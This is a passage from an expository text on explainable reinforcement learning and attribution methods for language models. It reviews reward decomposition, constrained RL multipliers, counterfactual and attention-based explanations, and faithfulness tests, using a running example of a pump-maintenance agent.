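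Juozapaitis and colleagues used a different rule. In the next state s′, it first finds the action a⁺ with the highest total value, then moves every component's estimate towards

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺),

where r_c is the reward just received for that component and γ is the discount on later rewards. All the components now describe the same future. They proved that this rule converges to the correct values when the agent stores a separate number for every state and action, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks. Another rule they tested, drSARSA, learns the values of the agent's behaviour during training, including its random exploratory actions. That could make a pump look more dangerous than it will be once the agent stops experimenting.

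They tried the rules in Cliffworld, a grid of cliffs, gold and treasure small enough for them to calculate the right answers. Their own rule and drSARSA came very close to those answers, while HRA stayed far from them. The HRA agent would stand directly below a treasure and walk into a wall until the episode ended. Its component values showed that it did this because it expected to collect some gold as well after any move that didn't end the game. The values correctly explained the agent's behaviour but were false as predictions, and an engineer needs to keep those two uses separate.

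The result from Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket landing, is more relevant to safety. The agent gets 100 points for landing safely and loses 100 for crashing. It also gets smaller "shaping" rewards that guide its learning, for example for slowing down or nearing the pad. Close to the ground, where a crash should matter most, the minimal explanation for firing the main engine consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. The agent landed well, but the crash penalty had little to do with it. A pump agent could likewise shut down at the right times because of a small bonus for low vibration, then become unsafe when someone adjusts the bonus.

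The method's inventors gave these demonstrations themselves, without a user study. An engineer with a simulator can run her own check by making the agent take each action many times and adding up the injuries, repairs and downtime that follow. This is slow when harms are rare. At a 1% risk of injury, 10,000 runs produce about 100 injuries, which still leaves an error of about 10% in the estimated injury rate.

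Checks of this kind don't help with a harm that the designer left out. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the split into components as happening before training, and the designer decides what counts as a component. If a single term covers injuries to both employees and contractors, the explanation can't show that the agent protects employees better. Fumes that drift into a neighbouring building will never appear as a reason for or against an action if no term covers them.

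Some agents don't choose actions by comparing Q-values. In an actor-critic agent, one network chooses the action and another estimates values to train it. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the decomposition to a broad class of these agents. The component values then describe the behavior that training encouraged, which the network choosing the action may not have learned perfectly.

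### A safety limit and its price

A designer may prefer not to put a dollar value on an injury at all. Constrained reinforcement learning lets her set a limit instead. The agent maximizes its expected reward J_R while keeping its expected harm J_H no higher than a limit d. (Papers in this field write J_C, for "cost", instead of J_H.) A common training method, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, turns the limit into a penalty:

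L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_H(π) − d),

where π is the policy and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty per unit of harm. The policy learns to make L as large as possible, and meanwhile the training algorithm keeps adjusting the penalty:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_H(π) − d)),

with η setting the size of each step. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

Once training settles, λ can be read as the cost of tightening the limit, per expected injury prevented. Suppose the reward is in dollars, the limit is 0.020 expected injuries a year, and λ settles at $4 million per expected injury. Lowering the limit to 0.019 would then cost the plant about $4,000 a year (0.001 × $4,000,000). This follows because the agent saves $4 million in penalties for each expected injury it avoids. If preventing a little more harm cost less than $4 million per expected injury, the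 agent would already have gained by preventing it, and if it cost more, the agent would have gained by allowing a little more harm.

In a single decision, λ corresponds to V, the value of an avoided injury, in the rule p × V > C. The agent usually learns separate estimates of future reward and future harm, so an engineer can multiply the difference in harm between two actions by λ and compare the result with the difference in reward.

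V is a judgement about how bad an injury is, whereas λ depends on where the designer set the limit and how expensive safety is at that plant. If the plant replaced its pumps with safer ones, λ would fall even though people cared about injuries as much as before.

In several situations, λ is not the rate at which the agent trades reward for less harm. The first is unfinished training. The usual update raises λ as long as the agent exceeds the limit on harm, so λ peaks just as the agent gets back within the limit. By then the penalty is too high, and the agent becomes overcautious. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes the resulting oscillation, in which λ is a quarter of a cycle out of step with the harm, and proposes an update that damps it. A value of λ read during such a cycle could be several times too high or too low.

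A multiplier of zero means only that the limit isn't restricting the agent, perhaps because the designer set it too loosely. When no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps growing, so a huge value reflects an impossible limit. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), on motion planning for self-driving cars, uses these extremes as a safety signal. It learns a separate multiplier for each state and classifies the state as safe if the multiplier is zero, at the edge of the limit if it's positive and finite, and unsafe if it's infinite. In practice, "infinite" means above a threshold the designers chose. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that its learned state-by-state multipliers are well calibrated for assessing risk. An ordinary λ can't show whether a particular state is safe, because it's a single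 number for the average over everything the agent does.

The price also holds only for small changes. Cutting the limit from 0.020 to 0.005 could cost far more than $4 million per injury avoided, because the cheap precautions run out first. If the plant's choices are all-or-nothing, such as whether to inspect a pump, the price may jump at certain limits. Finally, the price is in dollars only if the agent's rewards are. Engineers often rescale rewards or add shaping rewards to help training, and a λ of 4 "reward points" per injury can't be read as a dollar amount until someone undoes the rescaling.

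### Comparing the chosen plan with its rivals

Component values explain one action at a time, but someone approving a maintenance schedule or a delivery route wants to know whether a different plan would have suited her better. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, built a planner that explains its plan by showing the best alternatives it rejected. In their example, a robot crosses a building, and the planner minimizes a weighted sum of its travel time, its collisions and its intrusion on people in private areas. The designer sets the weights in advance.

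To explain a plan, the program solves the problem again for each objective, requiring that objective to improve by a minimum amount while the others worsen as little as possible. The resulting plan is better than the chosen one on that objective, and no other plan beats it on every objective. The program then fills in a template to say, for example, that the robot could have saved five minutes by taking another route but judged the saving not worth 0.4 more expected collisions. If the required improvement is too small, the alternative is nearly the same as the chosen plan and the user learns nothing from it. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore asked for a larger improvement and let the program fall short of it at a penalty.

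An experiment tested the explanations on 99 people recruited online. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 for every second of travel, and had to decide whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. In half the scenarios, the robot had planned with different priorities. Everyone saw the plan and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and about half the participants also saw the explanation with one to three alternatives.

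The explanations raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 3.8, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 7.1. The paper's discussion overstates this by describing people as "3.8 times more likely to be correct", which confuses odds with probabilities. In the fitted model, explanations raised a typical participant's chance of being right from about 68% to 89% when the robot shared her priorities, and from 44% to 75% when it didn't. So without explanations, people were right less than half the time when the robot had the wrong priorities, yet they were just as confident in those cases as in the others.

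The test favours the method, because participants who were shown the alternatives already had prices and only had to total up each plan and pick the cheapest. A plant manager who has never put a figure on an injury would find the comparison harder to use, though seeing that the cheaper schedule adds 0.01 expected injuries might help her decide on a figure. The explanation's estimates also come from the planner's own model of the building or plant, so if the model understates the risk, every plan will look too safe.

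### Showing what the other action would have led to

Figures such as "0.4 more expected collisions" may mean little to people who don't work with them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) describes COViz, a method that shows people videos instead. COViz runs an agent in a simulator and pauses at every state. It forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets the normal policy continue for seven steps and records the result. It then rewinds and lets the agent take its preferred action. The viewer sees both futures on the same screen. Hundreds of these pairs would be too many to watch, so the program keeps the four whose final states differ most in value to the agent.

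Amitai and colleagues trained three agents to drive a car on a simulated highway, each with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. They then asked people which of two rewards an agent prioritized. In the first study, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation. Those who saw only clips of the agent driving were right 31% of the time, compared with 42% for COViz, 45% for bar charts of the reward components and 64% for the two together. In a second study, 49 people used all three explanations and were right 40% of the time with COViz, 48% with the bar charts and 63% with both.

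The combination clearly helped in both studies. The scores for the single methods are harder to interpret. Amitai and colleagues describe them as better than guessing, but guessing would get half the questions right if each offered only two answers. Participants' opinions did not match the scores. In the second study, 53% ranked the combination last, and 57% ranked COViz first, although it had the lowest score of the three.

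Other studies also found that component values work best alongside another kind of explanation. Amitai and colleagues describe an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which people understood a game-playing agent significantly better than a control group only when they saw both reward bars and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affected the agent's choice. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports that reward components were more useful for identifying an agent's priorities than a summary of its behaviour at decisive moments, but that adding the summary helped when the priorities differed only slightly.

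These results don't show that people can use COViz to see how an agent trades safety against speed. All three highway agents had the same collision penalty, which wasn't among the components that participants saw or answered questions about. Videos also show small risks poorly. If the pump has a 1% chance of injuring someone, about 99 out of 100 videos of it continuing to run will show no injury. Forcing a single action may also change little, since an agent made to run the pump today can shut it down tomorrow. Amitai and colleagues had this problem with the highway agents when an early method of picking states chose moments after which the car soon returned to its original path.

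### Adding risk estimates to a map of the policy

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) presents explanations designed specifically for safety. The method takes a finished policy and trains two estimators on its behaviour, one for future reward and one for future safety violations. A clustering program then groups similar states. The explanation is a diagram in which each node is a group of states, labelled with its average reward and risk estimates, and arrows show the actions that lead from one group to another. Some of the agents have a separate safety policy that takes over when the estimated risk passes a threshold. For these agents, the diagram also labels each arrow as a task decision or a safety decision.

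The labels record which policy was in control, so they help explain why the agent acted. The risk estimates don't, because xSRL adds them after training. Even an agent that never learned anything about risk would get a diagram with risk estimates at every node. Those estimates would show how dangerous its choices were, but not whether the danger had influenced them.

Shefin and colleagues tested how closely the diagrams matched the agents in a simulated navigation task. The diagram predicted an undisturbed agent's action 63% of the time. When an adversary interfered with the agent's actions, this fell to 32–43%, depending on the agent's safety mechanism. Their introduction claims that the error in the risk estimates stays under 33.5%, but the errors in their results range from 33% to 63%. The error was largest for the one agent that had learned task and safety together, so they recommend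 keeping the safety policy separate. This suggestion is reasonable but not well established, because they compared only three safety mechanisms.

The paper also reports a study in which 270 people had to predict what an agent would do at high risk, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely.

| What participants saw | Correct, agents without protection | Correct, agents with a safety mechanism |
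|---|---|---|
| Reward and risk estimates for single states | 48% | 69% |
| Diagram without estimates | 60% | 74% |
| Diagram with estimates (xSRL) | 60% | 77% |

Most of the benefit came from the diagram. Adding the risk estimates made no difference for the unprotected agents and a difference of less than four percentage points for the protected ones. Participants also had to pick the safer of two agents. For one of the safety mechanisms, 83% chose correctly from the plain diagram, 70% from the full xSRL version and only 40% from the estimates alone. These results suggest that risk figures for isolated moments can mislead people about how safe an agent is overall. They don't prove that adding the estimates to the diagram did harm, because each group had 30 people and the gap between the two diagram versions was only four people.

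### Removing a behaviour to see what it contributed

A trade-off can also lie in a habit that is visible only across several decisions, such as putting off inspections for a few days at a time. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) looked for such habits in agents that pursue two objectives at once, with weights chosen by the user. For each set of weights, they recorded 25 episodes, cut them into overlapping 20-step pieces and grouped similar pieces into clusters. They trained one copy of the agent on all the recordings, then further copies, each with one cluster left out. If leaving out a cluster raises one objective and lowers the other, the behaviour in that cluster was part of how the agent balanced them.

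The clearest result came from a simulated two-legged runner whose objective gave equal weight to speed and saving energy. Leaving out one cluster raised the copy's speed score by 34% and lowered its energy-saving score by 15%. In that cluster, the robot took small, slow hops, which fits the idea that it hopped to save energy. (The paper's discussion reverses the effect of leaving out this cluster, but its table and pictures agree with the description here.) Leaving out a cluster of long, fast strides had the opposite effect, lowering the speed score by 29% and raising the energy-saving score by 11%.

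A third cluster doesn't fit the pattern. It also consisted of long, fast strides, yet speed rose by 24% when Rajapakse and colleagues removed it. This may be partly because the method explains a copy of the agent. The runner's copy was already 10% slower than the original before the researchers removed anything, and the copy of a simulated swimmer fell 23% short of the original's distance at equal weights. Differences of that size could hide a real effect, and the results don't show how much they would vary if the training were repeated. None of the three simulated robots had a safety objective, and there was no user study. A plant could still use the approach if it had the resources to train a new copy for every habit it wanted to examine. It could remove the episodes in which the agent postponed inspections and compare injuries and spending before and after.

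### Rewards that nobody wrote down

For many tasks, designers can't write a good reward function, so they train a neural network to imitate people's judgements and use its output as the reward. Nobody can read the resulting formula. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains such a reward by showing two short courses of action from the same starting point, with the average reward for each. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, a user can guess that the function penalizes swerving.

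The guess is easier when the two courses are short and similar but differ clearly in reward. Wehner and colleagues score each pair on these criteria and three others: the choice of action should matter at the starting point, the alternative should be realistic, and each new pair should add something to the earlier ones. One of their two algorithms searches a tree of possible action sequences for the pair with the best score. The other departs from the agent's path for a few steps and then lets the policy continue.

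They tested the explanations in a small simulated fire rescue, using a neural network in place of a person. After training on the pairs, the network predicted the rewards of new courses of action more accurately, though not perfectly. It is unclear whether people would learn as much, because a network can study a thousand pairs and a person will look at perhaps a dozen.

Language model agents are even further from having a written objective. When developers train a model on human feedback, the learned reward is typically a single score for a whole response, with no separate terms for injury and downtime. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) explains a high score by finding training examples that resemble the response, and warns that the explanation can be inaccurate when even the closest example is rather different. If a language model keeps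 the pump running, this method could show an engineer similar answers that human raters had preferred, but not how much weight the model gave the risk of injury against the $20,000.

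## Attention maps and other scores of what the agent used

A language model has no readable reward function, but it does compute attention weights. Each weight is the share that one word's representation contributes when the model updates another's. Anyone who can run the model on their own computers can extract these weights and draw them as a coloured map over the prompt. If the map of the pump's work order is darker over "1%" than over "$20,000", an engineer still can't conclude that the injury mattered more to the decision than the expense did, because of the formula used to compute the weights.

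### How attention works

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Current models are mostly transformers, which update these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, the model computes three new vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens before it to decide how much to take from each, and the values are what it takes. For all tokens at once, the calculation is

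Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token. QKᵀ contains a match score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key vector, stops the scores from growing just because the vectors are long. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so each token's attention weights are positive and add up to 1.

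Suppose the pump agent is about to write its decision, and only three tokens matter: "1%", "$20,000" and "seal", with match scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so the attention weights are 67%, 24% and 9%.

A map shows these weights but not the values they multiply. Suppose the value vector for "1%" would raise the log-odds of a shutdown by 0.3 if it received all the attention, and the one for "$20,000" would lower them by 2. The risk then contributes 0.67 × 0.3, or about +0.2, and the cost contributes 0.24 × (−2), or about −0.5. The risk gets almost three times as much attention, but the cost has more than twice the effect, in the opposite direction.

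Because attention weights are never negative, they can't show whether an input pushed the agent toward or away from a choice. A heavy weight on "1%" is equally consistent with an agent that treats a 1% risk as a reason to stop the pump and one that treats "only 1%" as a reason to keep running it.

### Making a map

Each layer of a transformer runs the attention calculation several times in parallel, in units called heads that have their own queries, keys and values. LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model, has 16 layers of 32 heads, giving 512 possible maps for every token it writes. Anyone drawing a map has to pick one of these or average them. The invented attention weights below, taken at the moment of decision, show how much that choice could matter in the pump example.

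| Part of the work order | Tokens | One chosen head | Average of all heads and layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 5% | 52% |
| "1% chance of injuring a worker" | 8 | 48% | 8% |
| "$20,000" | 4 | 6% | 6% |
| Everything else | 120 | 41% | 34% |

The chosen head makes the agent look preoccupied with safety. The average shows only slightly more attention to the risk than to the cost, and attention per token is lower for the risk (1%) than for the cost (1.5%). None of these measures is the correct one.

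The first token's large share of attention is realistic. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) measured average attention in several small language models. In GPT-2, a token 95 positions back received an average weight of 0.0017. At 100 positions back, the average was 0.0156, because that position was the start of the text in the samples. Attention also fades with distance. A token 20 positions back received about half as much as one 10 positions back. If the work order states the cost after the risk, the cost may be darker on the map for that reason alone.

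A map of a late layer has a further problem. By then, the vector at the position of "worker" also contains information from other tokens, so attention to that position isn't attention to the word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a correction called attention rollout. A layer adds the result of attention to each token's existing vector, so they average the attention matrix W with the identity matrix I, which represents what a token keeps of itself:

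A = 0.5W + 0.5I.

Rollout then multiplies these matrices from the last layer back to the first. Suppose "worker" gives 80% of its attention to "1%" in layer 1, and the deciding token gives 90% of its attention to "worker" and none to "1%" in layer 2. A map of layer 2 alone would show no attention to "1%". Rollout halves both weights and multiplies them (0.45 × 0.40), which gives "1%" a share of 18%.

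Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer model trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, ranked the words by how much the prediction changed, and compared that ranking with the ranking by attention. The rank correlation for raw attention was 0.69 in the first layer but only 0.29 in the last, while rollout reached 0.71 in the last. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared attention with gradients (how sharply the output responds to a small change in each word), no version did better than 0.14. Rollout still ignores the value vectors, so, like raw attention, it doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the output. Their model could attend to words in both directions, and they warned that in models that attend only to earlier words, as text-generating models do, rollout will favour the start of the text unless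 someone corrects for it.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention maps, which researchers were already using as explanations. They used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the words with the most attention should also be the ones that matter by other measures, and moving the attention elsewhere should change the prediction.

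The networks often failed both tests. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 for movie reviews and about 0.1 for posts about hockey and baseball. In one negative review, most of the attention fell on "waste", but Jain and Wallace found a very different set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random also barely changed the prediction.

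A likely reason is that the LSTM mixes information between words, as the late layers did in Abnar and Zuidema's work. Its vector for "waste" already contains information about the words around it, so the network can recover the sentiment from many positions. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simpler encoder that handled each word separately, the correlation for movie reviews rose to about 0.65.

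Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substituted weights. Jain and Wallace had shuffled the weights or searched automatically for different ones, separately for each text, without changing the rest of the network, so they hadn't shown that any trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have several valid explanations and that attention can be one of them.

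They first checked whether the networks needed attention. Forcing equal weights on every word lowered the score for classifying news stories only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that task couldn't be used to test attention. For predicting diabetes from hospital notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, it scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. It scored 0.503 with weights from a network deliberately trained to attend differently while making the same predictions. So the original weights contained information about which words mattered. On an anemia task, however, the deliberately different weights worked just as well.

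The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention can provide useful information about which words matter across a dataset. But an engineer asking why the agent shut down a particular pump needs a reliable ranking of the facts in one work order, and the correlations that both papers accept are evidence against using attention to produce it.

### Saliency maps for game-playing agents

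Reinforcement learning researchers had similar trouble with saliency maps, which they usually make by blurring or masking part of the screen and measuring how much the agent's output changes. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had further experimental support.

They then tested three claims of their own about agents trained on Atari games, using a version of the games that let them change the game itself as well as the picture. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the map lit up around a "tunnel" through the wall, which seemed to fit the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. When the researchers slid the bricks sideways, the tunnel was still there, but the highlight grew stronger or weaker depending on the tunnel's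 new position. This test measured only the map, so it doesn't show whether the agent aimed at tunnels.

In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own character. Resetting the score, randomising it, freezing it or making it count down all hurt the agent's play, by different amounts, so the map was right that the score mattered. But the score's brightness hardly changed between these conditions, and a reader could not tell from it what the agent was using the score for or how badly it would play when the score was wrong.

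The third claim was that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats, because enemies close to the player seemed brighter on the map. In 1,000 recorded frames, two of the five enemies showed a weak but statistically significant relationship between distance and brightness, but one got brighter as it came closer and the other got dimmer. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, none of the five showed a relationship. People had seen a sensible risk response in the map because they expected one. An engineer who sees a vibration sensor light up on such a map just before a shutdown could make the same mistake.

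### Moving the attention and checking the output

Much of this evidence comes from networks unlike today's language models. Dangal and Shakya altered attention in four newer text-generating transformers, GPT-2, OPT-1.3B, and the 1B and 3B versions of LLaMA-3.2. They raised the match scores of every article, preposition and punctuation mark before the softmax. They had reason to think these tokens help a model keep track of earlier text, so more attention to them should have improved its predictions.

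At its largest setting, the bonus raised the average attention weight on these words, measured five positions back, by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in LLaMA-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). Because these weights are small, the intervention moved far less than 16 to 24% of the models' total attention. Behaviour improved little overall. GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3B got worse, but that result comes from two runs.

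Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only at five positions back, but many of their null results are for words 40 to 90 positions back, where the bonus may have had less effect. The models are also small and were not trained to follow instructions. A closer test for the pump agent would apply the bonus to "1%" and check whether shutdowns become more frequent.

The paper's second argument doesn't work. LLaMA-1B's attention fades more steeply with distance than OPT-1.3B's, and at 80 tokens LLaMA-1B picked the right name out of four in 58.5% of trials, compared with 84% for OPT-1.3B. The model whose attention faded more did worse, as fading attention would predict, but the paper presents this result as the opposite of that prediction. The intervention is better evidence, and it suggests that increasing attention to a word doesn't reliably increase the word's influence on the output.

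### Attribution methods that go beyond attention

Some attribution methods include information that an attention map leaves out. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) introduces Grad-ELLM, which multiplies each token's attention score by its value vector and by the gradient of the output. This is close to the calculation that gave +0.2 for the risk and −0.5 for the cost, but Grad-ELLM then sets negative results to zero. If the agent shuts the pump down, the cost, which was a reason against that decision, would score zero and look as though the agent had ignored it. Running such a method for both "keep running" and "shut down" gives each side of the trade-off a chance to appear.

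**Integrated gradients** keep the sign. The method compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a blank prompt, and moves from one to the other in m small steps. The score for input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ,

where f is the output being explained and each gradient is taken at the point x′ + (k/m)(x − x′). Averaging along the path matters for an agent that shuts down whenever the risk is above 0.5%. At a 1% risk, a slightly higher or lower figure changes nothing, so the gradient there is close to zero, but the path from zero passes the threshold and picks up the effect.

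The fitted rule for the pump agent, log-odds = 1.2r − 0.3c, makes the scores easy to calculate. At a 1% risk and a $20,000 cost, with a baseline of zero for both, the risk scores +1.2 and the cost −0.6, which add up to the full 0.6 in favour of a shutdown. If the baseline is instead a routine work order with a 0.5% risk and the same $20,000 cost, the risk scores +0.6 and the cost scores 0. Both sets of scores are correct for their baselines, but a map seldom shows which baseline it uses.

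With a language model, the path runs between token vectors, and the points in between don't correspond to any words. Engineers also usually want to predict how a model would respond to a changed input. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that a method may do no better than random guessing at this if, like integrated gradients, it is linear and divides up the whole change in the output.

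**Attention-aware relevance propagation** starts from the output score and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each layer divides the score among its inputs and, in principle, preserves the total. The rules for attention and other nonlinear steps need special care. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* describes an efficient version that multiplies the input by a modified gradient, so it needs only one backward pass. An earlier related method, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), combined relevance with gradients to produce a separate map for each possible answer, which raw attention can't do. However, this method removes negative contributions.

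*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compared attribution methods on models of gene activity, and this method scored highest for faithfulness on every model. Integrated gradients scored nearly as high on one model (1.16 against 1.28) but much lower on another (0.07 against 0.95), where attention rollout scored about zero. These models process gene data instead of instructions, so the ranking may not carry over to an agent given a work order.

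**Attribution graphs** trace how the prompt influences the decision of an agent that reasons in writing before it acts. Suppose the pump agent writes "The expected harm is $40,000" and then "Shut down". A method that scores only the prompt's direct influence on the decision misses any influence that passed through the first sentence. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, score each sentence's influence on every later one, set negative scores to zero, rescale the rest to add up to 1, and multiply the scores along each path back to the prompt.

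Suppose the written sentence accounts for 70% of the influence on the decision, "worn seal" for 20% and "1%" for 10%. If we look only at the prompt, the seal seems to matter twice as much as the risk. But if the written sentence drew 60% of its content from "1%" and 40% from "worker", the total for "1%" is 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 52%.

Walker and Ewetz tested their graph with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences, it spread credit more evenly across the sentences that mattered in 17 of 20 comparisons. All the tasks had a correct answer, and none involved weighing one consideration against another. Dropping negative scores does little harm when the aim is to identify which facts went into a sum, but in the pump case it could leave out the $20,000.

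**Learned attribution** finds the scores by training. Arora and colleagues give every internal component of a model, such as an attention head, a score that starts at zero. At each training step, they choose a random number k, let roughly the k highest-scoring components work normally, and replace the others' activity with activity from a contrasting input. They then adjust the scores so that the model still gives its original answer. For the pump, the contrasting input could be the same work order with a 0.1% risk. The scores would then rank the components by how much they contribute to the model's different responses to the two risks.

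Arora and colleagues report that their method leads a public benchmark for this task, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up, and that it beat both integrated gradients and attention-aware relevance propagation in their own tests. The method ranks parts of the model rather than parts of the prompt, so an engineer would still have to find out what those parts do. She would also need the model's weights and a set of matched work orders.

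### Scoring attributions by removing input

Researchers usually score attribution methods with versions of the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests, which respectively delete the highlighted parts of the input and keep only those parts. Walker and Ewetz deleted sentences in order of their scores and tracked how fast the probability of the original output fell. Their graph-based method improved all 80 results in their main tables, by 11% on average for fact retrieval and question answering, and by 16% for maths.

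Deletion tests favour methods that work by deletion. On the maths problems with the 3B Llama model, scoring sentences by removing them did slightly better than integrated gradients on the deletion test (0.213 against 0.229, where lower is better), but much worse at covering the sentences known to matter (0.420 against 0.635, where higher is better). With the 8B model, removing sentences did better on both measures.

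Another weakness is that the result depends on how much text is left. One popular test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, then measures how much of the original output remains. A method that gives every token a high score keeps more text and so does better. Huang and Chan showed this on movie reviews. Random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on the test, beating integrated gradients, a standard method, which kept 18 words and got 0.089.

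To fix this, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of the text. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 average 0.42. Their square roots are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.6 and stay in the same order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and average the results.

The corrected test covered Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For every method, including raw attention, keeping the highly scored words preserved the output better than keeping random ones. The methods compared less favorably with random scores when the highly scored words were removed. On one of the models, integrated gradients and random scores tied at 0.499, and raw attention scored 0.507. On the other, Grad-ELLM came first with 0.919, followed by integrated gradients at 0.864, random scores at 0.779 and raw attention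 at 0.768.

Those last averages depend heavily on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where scores went above 2. Across the other four datasets, raw attention averages 0.57, Grad-ELLM 0.55 and random scores 0.50, so Grad-ELLM loses its lead and attention is no longer worse than chance. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the words. These results don't suggest that current methods can reliably pick out the two or three facts that settled a decision. The methods also can't be ranked overall, because Huang and Chan, Walker and Ewetz, and Arora and colleagues each tested their own method against a different set of rivals.

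### Turning a map into evidence

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are good for exploring and poor for explaining, and the later work on language models supports treating attention and attribution maps the same way. A map can tell an engineer what to test next. If the pump agent's map highlights "1%", these checks would show whether the highlight means anything:

1. State a claim that could turn out false. Atrey and colleagues suggest naming what is highlighted, what the agent has supposedly learned from it and what behaviour should result. For the pump: the injury risk is highlighted, the agent has learned to weigh it against the cost, and so it will keep the pump running at 0.1% and shut it down at 4%.
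2. Redraw the map with the cost stated before the risk, with different layers and heads, and with attention counted per phrase and per token. If the risk leads in only some versions, the highlight may come from the way the map was made.
3. Use a second method that gives positive and negative scores, with at least two baselines. The risk should push towards a shutdown and the cost against it.
4. Over many work orders, remove the highlighted tokens and compare the effect with removing the same number of random ones.
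5. Replace "1%" with other realistic figures, leave the rest of the work order alone and see whether the decisions change as the claim predicts. A claim that passes the other four checks and fails this one is wrong, however convincing the map looks.

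## Changing the case to find what decided it

Suppose the pump agent shuts down a pump, and the plant manager wants to know why. The grid of choices gives the agent's average exchange rate, $4 million per expected injury. But a real work order contains details that the grid left out, such as a note about last month's accident, and any of them could have settled this decision. To find out, a tester can create a counterfactual case by changing one fact and leaving the rest alone, then have the agent decide again. This requires only a copy of the agent and of everything it had read before it decided.

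### From a list of factors to the smallest flip

The tester starts with a list of facts that might have mattered, drawn from the work order and from the agent's reasoning trace if it wrote one. Each fact gets a realistic replacement. She then restores the agent to the moment before its decision and runs every version many times, because the logged shutdown was only one draw from an agent whose choices vary. With the rule fitted earlier to the pump agent's decisions, 100 runs of each version might come out like this:

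| Version of the work order | Shutdowns in 100 runs | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original (1% risk, $20,000 shutdown) | 65 | |
| Risk lowered to 0.1% | 38 | −27 (−40 to −14) |
| Shutdown cost raised to $60,000 | 35 | −30 (−43 to −17) |
| Different pump manufacturer | 61 | −4 (−17 to +9) |

The interval for a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

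The risk and the cost both clearly mattered. The manufacturer may have had no effect, or it may have accounted for as much as 17 points, and narrowing that interval to ±5 points would take about 700 runs of each version. In a long list of factors, about one in every 20 irrelevant ones will show a "significant" effect by chance, so any surprising result needs a fresh set of runs to confirm it.

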